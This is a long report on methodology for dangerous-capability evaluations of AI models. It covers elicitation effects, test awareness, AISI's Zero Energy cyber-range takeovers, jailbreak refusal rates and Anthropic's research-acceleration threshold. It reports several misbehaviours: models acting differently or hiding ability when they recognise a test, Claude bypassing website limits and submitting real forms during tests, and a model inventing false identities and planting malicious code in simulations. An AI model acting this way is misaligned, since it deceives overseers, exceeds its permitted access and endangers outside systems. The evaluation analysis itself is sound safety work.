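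The effect of tools is harder to isolate because published comparisons usually change the model as well. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) estimates the combined effect of nine downgrades, such as less reasoning and fewer tools, on a software-engineering benchmark. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 80.8 per cent of the tasks, and the downgrades lowered the estimate to 9.9 per cent. Only three of the nine steps come from direct comparisons on that benchmark, and each of those also swaps in an older model, so much of the fall is due to weaker models rather than poor elicitation. The example still shows how small losses multiply. If each of nine settings keeps 90 per cent of a model's performance, only 39 per cent is left.

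*Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026) reports that fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) closed 25 to 39 per cent of the gap between four open models and a stronger one on chemical-weapons tasks. Testing an open model only as released can therefore understate what it could do after fine-tuning.

Repeated attempts matter most when a model succeeds only occasionally. If it solves a task 5 per cent of the time and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute let six models submit answers repeatedly. Compared with the first answer alone, scores rose by 6.4 points on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and by 17.3 points on Humanity's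 Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge in many subjects.

They also gave the models far more computing than usual, measured in tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write. Raising the token limit from 1 million to 10 million added 11.7 points on FrontierMath, and raising it from 64,000 to 5 million added 11.9 points on Humanity's Last Exam. The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems, and the gain varied widely between models. On a medical benchmark and one of two software benchmarks, a higher limit added only 0.3 points. Newer models tended to do more with high limits, so a test with a low fixed limit can understate their ability more than it does for older models.

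Extra spending doesn't always help. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), a much larger budget barely improved one model's results on Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) reports that success on Cybench did rise with spending. But it also reports that Claude Opus 4.8 came first on a test of defensive work with about a tenth of the tokens that DeepSeek's models used.

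A score that stays flat as the budget grows is some evidence that the model lacks the ability. McFadyen and colleagues caution that time limits, or software that handles long tasks badly, can also keep the score flat.

### The format of the question

Testers can also change a score by offering a list of answers to choose from. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) gave five models the same questions with and without such a list. Without the list, the models scored 4.8 points better on a test of social bias, 19.6 points better on a test of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and 9.2 points worse on a test of general knowledge. The models' ranking on sycophancy also changed, with GPT-5.2 the least sycophantic in one format and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other.

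A simple program marked the multiple-choice answers and an AI judge marked the open-ended ones, so these differences reflect the marking as well as the models. Marking can greatly affect the results. While testing other software, Gringras found that a programming error had created a false gap of 48 points.

A larger experiment, with 60,112 scored answers from six models, tested the effect of scaffolds, the software that organises a model's work on a task. Two of the three scaffolds changed average safety scores by less than a point. The third, which splits a question into parts and has the model answer each part separately, lowered the average by 7.3 points. It usually dropped the list of possible answers when it split the question, so it changed the format as well. On the sycophancy questions, this scaffold lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points but raised Llama 4's by 18.8, so testers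 can't work out a correction on one model and apply it to another.

Claude Opus 4.6 helped build the software that tested it, which is a weakness, but the finding about the third scaffold held when Gringras left that model out. Most of these tests also measure a model's behavior rather than its dangerous capabilities, so the general-knowledge result is the relevant one for capability. Attackers seldom have a list of answers that includes the right one, so a multiple-choice exam may overstate how much a model would help them.

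### The Frontier Lag audit

Readers can allow for weak elicitation only if a study reports its settings. Gringras and Salahshoor searched a database for academic papers published from January 2022 to April 2026 and found 18,574 that tested named language models on practical tasks in fields such as medicine, law and education. An AI model extracted the details from the abstracts and from the full text of 4,766 papers.

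One analysis compared the best model in each study with the best one publicly available when the researchers ran their tests, using an index that combines many benchmark scores into one number. In the median study, the best model was 10.45 points behind. That is more than the 7.9 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, a later and higher-tier model from the same company. The gap grew by about 4 points a year. In early 2026, the best model in a study was still most often GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released in 2024.

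The direction of this result is more certain than its size. Most papers did not state when the tests took place, so Gringras and Salahshoor assumed they took place 180 days before publication. Among 746 papers that gave a date, the median gap was only 3.5 points.

Few papers described how the researchers had elicited the models:

- 18 per cent of the papers available in full gave the date of testing.
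- 21 per cent of those testing a model with a reasoning mode reported whether it was on.
- Under 6 per cent of those testing a model that can use tools reported whether it had any.
- Just 36 of 3,052 papers reported every setting that applied.

Yet about half of the abstracts drew conclusions about AI in general. An abstract might report that "AI" fails at diagnosis even though the researchers had tested only one cheap, old model without tools.

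Gringras and Salahshoor found no sign that studies with pessimistic conclusions about AI used models further behind the frontier than optimistic studies did.

The audit did not repeat any of the studies with newer models, so it can't show how many of the conclusions were wrong. It also covers ordinary academic research, whereas AI companies and government institutes often test new models before release. The danger for threat estimates is that an official will cite an old paper as evidence of what AI can't do.

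### "The model failed, so it cannot"

Suppose that a model fails to break into a test network, and evaluators conclude that it could not help a criminal do so. Their conclusion depends on six premises:

1. The model tried, and did not refuse or hold back.
2. The test software recorded its work correctly.
3. The testers ran it often enough to notice an ability that works only occasionally.
4. Their prompts, tools, training and budget were at least as good as the criminal's.
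5. The criminal would have to do this task, or something at least as hard.
6. Nobody will find a better way to use the model while it is still available.

Evaluators can largely check the first two premises by reading the transcripts. The third is a question of statistics, and the fifth is the problem of proxy tasks. The fourth is harder to establish because a few testers have days or weeks with a model, while millions of people may use it for as long as they like.

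Arguably, no test can satisfy the fourth premise if it covers every possible attacker, so evaluators should match the resources of a particular one. CSIS recommends this, with separate comparisons for novices, experts, organisations and states. McFadyen and colleagues similarly argue that results at large computing budgets indicate what rich attackers could do, while results at small budgets indicate how easily poorer ones could misuse a model. For example, most teenagers couldn't afford a break-in that takes $50,000 of computing.

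This is a good answer as long as evaluators name the attacker in their conclusion. They can test the claim "this model could not help a criminal with $500", which is much narrower than "this model is not dangerous". Matching an attacker's low skill is riskier than matching an attacker's small budget, because one expert can build a good elicitation tool and put it on the internet for beginners to use. Evaluators who test what beginners could do should therefore include the best public tools, even if few beginners use them yet.

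### When stronger elicitation overstates

Strong elicitation can give testers help that the attacker in question could not get, as inside information did for GAO's weapon testers. In one version of the experiment by McFadyen and colleagues, the model received automatic feedback on whether each submission was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25.2 points with this feedback and 9.3 points without it, so about 16 points depended on the feedback. This feedback is fairly realistic for hackers, who can often see at once whether a break-in has worked, but someone following laboratory advice may wait days to find out whether it was right.

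Even the figure without feedback is generous, because a run counted as a success if any of its answers was correct, including one the model had later replaced. A person given several different answers still has to work out which one is right. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer, the success rate fell on most of the benchmarks.

Automatic scoring can also overstate what AI agents can do, because a program can pass all its automatic tests and still be too messy to use. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that AI agents perform substantially worse when the scoring considers the work as a whole instead of relying on an algorithm.

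Generous testing can still be useful. *CT0* (2026) calls scores from the best of many attempts "legitimate upper bounds for risk governance", but warns against comparing them with scores from a single attempt on a fixed budget. A score obtained with every possible aid is a worst-case bound, not an estimate of what an ordinary user would achieve. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting performance over a range of budgets, which lets readers look up the result for the budget of the attacker they are worried about.

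### How results age

A test result describes one model with one set of tools on one date. A failure goes out of date sooner than a success. A model that has broken into a network has shown that it could, although defenders may since have closed the gap it used. If the model failed, somebody may find a better prompt or build a better tool the following week, and a newer model may succeed without either.

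METR measures AI progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In November 2026, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues estimated in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the horizon on mostly software tasks was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows about tenfold in a year and triples in six months, so a study published six months after its tests would describe models with about a third of the time horizon of the newest ones.

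The full title of their report adds that capabilities "are getting harder to measure". One reason is that models have outgrown the tests. Most tasks behind the original measure took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 came close to the top of the scale, with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours and a 95 per cent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The previous best model's horizon was about five hours, so the result was compatible with almost no progress or with more than a tenfold advance. In January 2026 Cotra, who works at METR, predicted that the best horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, but by early March thought this much too low.

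METR has since added much longer tasks, on which the best public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours. It also added tasks that need judgement and that a program can't mark. One asked models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the resulting evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A fast-rising score on tasks a program can mark may therefore overstate progress at work that needs judgement. Tests of such work are slower to run because people have to mark them.

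The trend is better established than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyses METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take over the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Evaluators can therefore be more confident about how quickly a result goes out of date than about a model's exact horizon.

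Some developers allow for later improvements in a model's capability by setting their alarm thresholds below the level they consider dangerous. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave one company only 25 per cent for how it accounts for such improvements, because the company mentioned a "safety buffer" without explaining which improvements the buffer covered or how the company had forecast them. CSIS recommends regular retesting, and a new assessment whenever a model's performance changes materially. Retesting should include older models that people can still use, since new tools may make them more capable.

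### Models that recognise a test

Models increasingly suspect that they are being tested. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, reports that within a few months leading Chinese models went from almost never recognising tests to recognising them nearly as often as American ones.

Models can behave better or worse in tests than in ordinary use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings and restrictions in safety tests and in similar real work. All six did worse in the tests, so the tests made them look less safe than they were. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reported a quick and tentative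 experiment in which one newer model cheated much less often when told that it was in a test, while its predecessor barely changed. That pattern would make the newer model look safer than it is.

A good test result is less reassuring if a dangerous model would often recognise the test. Suppose evaluators think there is a 20 per cent chance that a model is dangerous, that a dangerous model would misbehave in 80 per cent of tests it did not recognise, and that a harmless one would never misbehave. If the model behaves well in a test it could not have recognised, the chance that it is dangerous falls to about 5 per cent. If a dangerous model would have a 50 per cent chance of recognising the test, and would always behave well when it did, the chance falls only to about 13 per cent. Low scores on capability tests are also less reassuring if a capable model might recognise the test and hide what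 it can do.

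## Defenders, access and budgets in cyberattack tests

Evaluators can test hacking more directly than any other dangerous capability. A simulated company network, called a cyber range, can run the same software as a real one, and no company is harmed if a model takes it over. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has experts build its ranges, and a model has to carry out a whole attack on one by itself.

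A range can still be much easier or harder than a real target, depending mainly on five conditions. Security staff may or may not be watching for intruders. The attacker may start outside the network or with some access already. The builders may plant a weakness for the model to find. The developer's safeguards, which make a model refuse to help with hacking, may be on or off. The testers decide how much time and money the model can spend.

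### The Zero Energy results

In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, AISI's simulation of a small, weakly defended company network. AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research, and took five months to design, build and secure. The security company SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed its design.

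*Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the technical report by AISI's cyber team, describes a test of whether a model could find its own way through a carefully designed network with no deliberately built attack path. The model had to gain administrator control of the company's research systems. AISI told it this goal but not how to reach it.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced the results on 1 December:

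| OpenAI model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Twelve successes in a row don't prove that GPT-6.2 Astra always succeeds. A model that solved the range 78 per cent of the time would have about a 5 per cent chance of solving it twelve times in a row, so GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate under these conditions is probably above 78 per cent. Both Astra models succeeded in every run, so their success rates can't show which is the better hacker, and only their times and costs distinguish them.

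The headline of Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, uses the fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The article also gives figures for the median run, which took about three times as long and cost over three times as much. Some coverage contrasted the five hours with the five months AISI had spent building the range. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that this compares passing a test with building one, and doesn't show how long human attackers would need.

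### Which way each condition pushed

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists most of the limitations AISI reported with its findings. Several made the attack easier than a real one, and others made it harder.

| Condition | Effect on the estimate of the danger |
|---|---|
| No security staff watching or responding | Overstates |
| Extra starting access, from a setup error | Overstates what an outsider could do |
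| One Windows protection off; updates from before September 2026 | Overstates for an up-to-date network |
| Safeguards off | Overstates what an ordinary customer could do |
| Expert-reviewed network with no planted weakness | Understates for a typical company |
| No internet access | Understates |
| No human helping the model | Understates what a skilled attacker could do with it |
| Small network without cloud services or real users | Either: fewer ways in, but less to search |

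AISI wants readers to treat the results as "a floor, not a ceiling". That is right about the models' skill, since better tools or a bigger budget could only have improved their performance. But it is wrong about the danger to a real company, because the first four conditions in the table all helped the models. A model that succeeds every time on an unmonitored network might succeed much less often if defenders were watching.

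### Nobody was watching

Zero Energy had automated protection on its computers, but no person or AI system investigated alerts or tried to remove the intruder. This may be the most important difference from a well-run company. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a separate evaluation, found that GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent on finding and exploiting software flaws, up from 85 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. On evasion, Astra scored 52 per cent and Sol 51. The newer model was therefore apparently no better at avoiding notice, a skill that Zero Energy hardly tested.

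Once somebody is watching, the length of an attack matters a great deal. Suppose that defenders have a fixed chance each hour of detecting and expelling the intruder, and that the model would otherwise always succeed. The detection rates here are invented, but the times come from AISI's runs:

| Chance of detection per hour | Success in 5.3 hours (fastest run) | In 15.4 hours (GPT-6.2 Astra's median) | In 42.6 hours (GPT-6 Astra's median) |
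|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 86% | 65% |
| 5% | 76% | 45% | 11% |
| 10% | 57% | 20% | 1% |

The two Astra models look equally dangerous on an unwatched network, but at a detection rate of 5 per cent an hour the faster one would succeed four times as often. Real detection rates vary widely. Some of GAO's weapon testers worked unnoticed for weeks, which implies a rate close to zero. A model that expected defenders might also work more slowly and quietly, so evaluators need to rerun the range with defenders in it rather than multiply AISI's success rate by a company's detection rate.

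### The setup error

A configuration mistake in the range let the models reach protected internal systems from the start, although they had no login details. AISI compares them to an attacker who already has a foothold in the network.

GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time on the same range, so AISI's mistake did not guarantee success. But a model had to discover the extra access before it could use it, and the Astra models may have succeeded partly because they were better at spotting the mistake. Sol's failure therefore doesn't show that the Astra models would have succeeded without it. AISI also says that Sol might have succeeded with more time, a larger budget or different prompts.

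For an outsider, the chance of success is the chance of getting a foothold multiplied by the chance of taking over the network from there. AISI's runs suggest that the chance of takeover from a foothold is high for an unwatched network of this kind, but they provide little evidence about the chance of getting the foothold. The next version of Zero Energy will test the two starting points separately. GAO had no such paired tests for weapon systems.

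### Planted weaknesses and hardened networks

When builders plant a weakness, they guarantee that the range has a solution, and the weakness may look like one from a textbook. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* describes tests in which every model scored close to the maximum against a planted flaw, but all nine leading models scored zero against a genuine flaw in a large, widely used piece of software. Booz Allen also reports that Anthropic's leading models spotted the genuine flaw and that one of them, Mythos, understood it well enough to exploit it, which is inconsistent with all nine scoring zero. Even if this later report is right, most of the models failed.

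Because AISI planted nothing, the Zero Energy result is much stronger evidence of skill than success on The Last Ones. The Astra models had to form hypotheses, test them and build some of their own tools, which AISI had not seen a model do in its earlier ranges.

Irregular, however, reported that GPT-6 Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". The two findings are compatible because "hardened" has no standard meaning. Zero Energy had a strong design, but it also had the setup error, one protection switched off and some missing updates. AISI says it can't quantify how much harder Zero Energy is than The Last Ones. Until evaluators share a scale, success against a "hardened" target doesn't show that a model could defeat the best-defended networks.

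Most companies' networks are much easier targets than Zero Energy. They have old equipment, forgotten settings and employees an attacker can deceive. A model can fail on Zero Energy and still be a danger to them. GPT-5.6 Sol, which never solved Zero Energy, scored 94 per cent on Irregular's simulated network attacks. An official who saw only AISI's result for Sol could badly underestimate what it can do.

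### What a run costs, and who could buy one

AISI gave models 100 million tokens per attempt at The Last Ones and found that Mythos Preview's performance was still improving at that limit. On Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens. Stopping each run at 70 million would have saved a few dollars a run, but unless the model had found a way to use fewer tokens, at least six of its twelve successes would have become failures and its success rate would have been 50 per cent or less.

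Almost any criminal could afford the median cost of $168, but that is the price of using a model without safeguards, which OpenAI does not sell to the public. OpenAI's *path to astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in the company's tests of cyber jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around the safeguards), so about one in twelve got through. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 per cent.

This is more reassuring if an attacker needs several answers than if one is enough. If attempts are independent, an attacker has a 59 per cent chance of getting at least one answer in ten attempts, but only about a 0.06 per cent chance of getting three answers in a row. Real attempts are not independent, because a trick that works once will often work again, so a long attack is easier than the second figure implies. But OpenAI also monitors accounts and applies stricter limits to those it considers risky,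 which makes repeated attempts harder.

AISI's result applies more directly to a state that steals the model, or to a dishonest security professional whom OpenAI allows to use a version with fewer refusals. The result supports OpenAI's decision to give both Astra models its highest risk rating for cyberattacks, since that rating concerns what the models can do.

Safeguards matter least for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, so a test without safeguards is close to the conditions in which criminals would use them. TechInformed's *open weight ai model kimi k3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Kimi K3, an open-weight model, reached step 17 on average on a weakly defended range, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. The agencies that tested it concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended companies by itself if given initial access.

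### Realism against containment

The most realistic test of a hacking model would remove its safeguards and connect it to the internet, as a capable attacker would, but this is also the test most likely to harm somebody. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was one of several such incidents. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security evaluations that summer, mostly by basic means.

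In October Anthropic disclosed that Claude had submitted real forms and worked around websites' restrictions during tests and internal use. The company responded by cutting off live web access in its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026).

The following month, the Australian government published advice for such tests, *Securing AI testing environments*. It recommends that testers limit a model's permissions, give it only short-lived credentials and rehearse an emergency shutdown. It also warns them not to rely on instructions to the model or on its built-in safeguards. The advice is sensible, especially when testers have switched those safeguards off. But some of these restrictions could lower the model's score, and a real attacker would not impose them.

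Cutting off internet access lowers scores more on some tasks than on others. An offline model can't look up a recently discovered flaw, download a tool or deal with real people. Yet both Astra models solved Zero Energy in every completed offline run. When an offline model fails, the test may understate its ability, because evaluators can't tell whether it lacked the skill or a piece of information it could have found online in seconds.

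The same limit affects tests of how a model chooses to behave. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*, describes a model that invented false identities and slipped malicious code into simulated software projects, without touching any real system. At a rate of 29.2 per cent, ten runs would reveal the behaviour at least once 97 per cent of the time. Offline tests can catch misbehaviour this common, but they might miss behaviour that occurs only once in a thousand runs, or only when a website behaves in a way the test's designers did not anticipate. Some models also recognise tests, and a crude copy of the web may make a test easier to recognise than the real web would.

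Anthropic's restriction will probably make some later tests understate the danger, but nobody has measured by how much. Evaluators could find out by giving a model harmless research and programming tasks with and without live internet access. If its score barely changed, they could trust offline failures more. They could also give the model a saved copy of the relevant websites and software, which would remove much of the disadvantage without letting it affect anyone outside the test.

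### Warnings and what followed

Cyberattacks happen every day, so forecasts about them are easier to check than forecasts about pandemics. In June 2026 the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that AI could transform cyber operations within months. By late September software makers were issuing fixes at record rates, but Martin reported that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. A sceptic could have concluded that the alliance had exaggerated.

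That conclusion would have held for about two months. On 24 November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Its reasons for the rise included cheap open models and freely available hacking software. It said none of the weaknesses the attackers used were new.

The rise supports the general warning, although it is described only as "marked", without a figure, and the agency may have been looking harder for AI than before. It doesn't confirm the Zero Energy result, because AISI tested whether a model could do original research against a well-designed network, while these attackers used known methods, faster and more cheaply, on organisations that had neglected basic security. Most of their targets were more like The Last Ones, which has weak defences, than Zero Energy.

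After AISI published its results, NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) described AI's progress as changing the risk for all organisations. The November attacks suggest that organisations with basic weaknesses should act first.

### Exaggerated fear or successful fixes

The record number of fixes may be one reason attacks had not risen by September. The NCSC found that attackers used no new weaknesses in the autumn, but this could be either because of the fixes or because attackers had never needed new ones.

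A hypothetical case shows how hard it is to tell whether a threat was overstated. Suppose researchers using AI find a critical flaw in software that runs on millions of websites, and its developers release an emergency fix. Many people fear that attackers will use AI to exploit the flaw before website owners can install the fix. A week later, nobody has reported mass attacks.

A quiet first week could mean that the fear was exaggerated or that the precautions worked. The number of victims depends on how many servers remain vulnerable and what share of those the attackers hit, so it will be small if either is small. Because both explanations predict a quiet week, the quiet alone is almost no evidence for one over the other.

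Researchers could get more useful evidence by setting up decoy servers without the fix. If attackers broke into them within days, that would show that the flaw is usable and that somebody is trying to use it. A lack of known victims, on the other hand, would suggest that attackers with AI are slower than the most alarmed people feared. The owners of millions of websites can't all install a fix within hours, so attackers that fast should have many victims, and somebody would probably notice at least some of them.

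A quiet week would therefore count against a forecast of mass attacks within a day or two, but barely against the milder claim that unprotected sites were in serious danger. Investigators could test that claim by comparing sites that installed the fix late with sites that installed it immediately. If attackers broke into many of the late sites, the emergency response prevented a great deal of harm, but if they mostly left those sites alone, the fear was exaggerated.

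## Precaution, incentives and the published verdict

A developer has to decide how to treat a new model before anyone can know whether it will do harm. If the tests are inconclusive, the developer may make a precautionary classification, treating the model as dangerous because the developer cannot rule out the danger. A finding that the model is dangerous is a stronger claim, because it needs evidence that the model can do the harmful thing.

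Both usually lead to the same safeguards and the same label, so someone who sees only the label can't tell which one the developer meant. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one new model in five is dangerous and the developer labels all of those. If it also labels 10 per cent of the harmless ones, a labelled model has a 71 per cent chance of being dangerous. If its tests are too weak to clear most harmless models, so it labels 60 per cent of them, the chance is 29 per cent. If it labels every new model, the label carries no information and the chance stays at 20 per cent.

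### Claude Opus 4, May 2025

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards, which it calls AI Safety Level 3. They make the model harder to steal and harder to use for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic said it had not determined whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold requiring these safeguards, but could no longer clearly rule it out, as it had for earlier models. It said it might relax the safeguards if later tests showed the model was below the threshold.

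Part of the evidence was Anthropic's own trial, in which access to Opus 4 raised people's scores more than access to the weaker Claude Sonnet 4 did. Anthropic judged that Sonnet 4 was below the threshold and released it without the stricter safeguards. It did not explain clearly which tests it relied on, or why it drew the line between these two models.

Novices in Active Site's later laboratory trial had access to both models and got no significant benefit from them. This result does not refute the May decision, because Anthropic had claimed only that it could not rule out the danger, and the trial was too small to rule it out either.

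### OpenAI's "Critical" rating

OpenAI's highest cyber rating, "Critical", requires much stronger evidence. The 2025 version of its framework reserved that rating for a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real systems without human help, or carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. In its tests, AISI gave both Astra models a goal but no route to it, and both took over the Zero Energy network in every completed run.

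That is close to a positive finding on the second part of the definition. The remaining doubt is about the word "hardened", which has no standard meaning. Readers will think the rating is proved if they take "hardened" to mean well-designed, but will see it as a precaution if they take the word to mean the best-defended networks in the world.

People may also take the word "Critical" to mean that the public is in critical danger, although the rating covers only what the models can do.

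### A threshold met by expectation

Anthropic's verdict on its own research in November 2026 was a third kind, a forecast. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises how the company's safety policy defines the threshold. It is met when Anthropic observes or expects its models' capabilities to improve at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the work. The speed-up must also plausibly come from AI doing research, rather than from more computing power or other inputs.

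In early November Anthropic told prospective investors, in the filing for its initial public offering, that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. In an amended version on 10 November, the company said it had met the threshold, based on expected future models and the overall rate of progress "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

A rule that counts expectations has an advantage, because safeguards take time to build and a company that waits for proof may act too late. But "met" suggests that something has already happened, and a newspaper that leaves out the second half of the sentence will report a doubling that Anthropic did not say it had seen. The forecast is also hard to score because, as Cotra summarises it, the definition sets no date by which the expected doubling must arrive.

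Cotra thinks the threshold had already been crossed based on observation alone, according to a report METR published five days before the amended filing. She works at METR but did not work on that report or see its unredacted version.

### The August risk report

Anthropic's public risk report in August had been more reassuring. It acknowledged that AI had sped up the company's research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR read the private version, which was less certain. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

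METR calculated from the private numbers that one important indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97 times, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". A simple calculation supports this. If the true figure was equally likely to be above or below 1.97, with a 95 per cent chance of being within a factor of 1.5 of it, the chance that it exceeded 2 was about 47 per cent. Anthropic's suspicion that its estimate was too high would lower that chance somewhat, but "not yet" suggests a chance close to zero.

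The public statement was therefore an understatement, judged by the evidence Anthropic had at the time. The error concerned the one number on which the threshold depends, and it was in the reporting, since the private version included the uncertainty. The two sides disagreed less about the danger itself. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but judges it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

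METR's own estimate came out the same day. Most of its team concluded that by October Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure near 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on an index combining many benchmarks had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

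This estimate draws on later models, so it can't show that the August statement was wrong when Anthropic made it. The case for an understatement rests on the private report.

In its summary of the story, AP (2026) removed more of the uncertainty. It wrote that Anthropic is developing its systems "around twice as quickly" as a year ago, without giving the range or the restriction to well-specified tasks.

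### What outsiders could check

METR's access to Anthropic changed a good deal during the autumn of 2026. In September, METR (2026) published a summary of its pre-release tests of Claude Mythos 5.1. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) covered another part of the August report. The assessment of research acceleration followed in November.

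| METR's work | What METR could see | Anthropic's power over the text | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1, September | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, one interview, ten working days with the model | Could review and edit the summary | METR approved the final text |
| Misalignment review, October | Anthropic's internal risk report only | Could veto or redact | No redactions, only minor changes |
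| Research acceleration, November | Internal data and about fifteen interviews over eleven weeks | Could redact anything not public | Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative |

Better access came with heavier redaction, unsurprisingly, since the most informative evidence about a company's research is often what its rivals most want. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that the redactions removed confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". According to Brinsa, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. If AI is speeding up research dangerously, publishing details of how it does so would increase the danger, so the company's reason is a good one even for people who distrust its commercial motives.

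The redactions still prevented outsiders from testing the most important claims. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration, but Cotra notes that its reasons are among the redacted parts. METR says the public has to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". METR in turn had to trust Anthropic, because it worked from the company's records and interviews and neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models.

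METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its conclusions depended on that material, and it published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly where the gaps are, which an edited summary would not show them. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wanted fewer redactions but accepted them in exchange for having the report, and proposed that Congress demand the full version. A second reader with full access, such as a government institute, could confirm or dispute METR's conclusions without publishing the secrets.

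### Whether the evidence supports the verdict

A 2025 critique of reports by OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic argued that the companies' published results mostly failed to support their conclusions. OpenAI's o3, for example, matched or beat experts on three of four biology tests, but OpenAI concluded that its models were only "on the cusp" of helping novices make known biological threats. It did not explain how it reached this conclusion or what score would have changed it. DeepMind shared six multiple-choice results, with no human scores for comparison, and concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked dangerous biological capabilities.

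According to the critique, o3's scores seemed to suggest dangerous capability and certainly did not rule it out. The second claim has held up better than the first, since the biology studies found that models of o3's generation could excel in exams and still give novices little measurable help in a laboratory. But OpenAI could not have known this at the time, so the criticism of its reasoning stands, even though the company's cautious wording may have been about right.

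*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a 2025 audit of twelve companies, found a related weakness in their rules. It scored each company's framework on 65 criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34 per cent, Cohere came last with 8 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so impossible standards do not fully explain the low scores. The audit covered only what companies had written down, which may differ from what they do.

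Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept. This matters for precautionary classification because nobody can rule out a danger completely. If a company has not decided whether "ruled out" means a chance below 1 in 100 or below 1 in 10,000, it can give either verdict on the same evidence.

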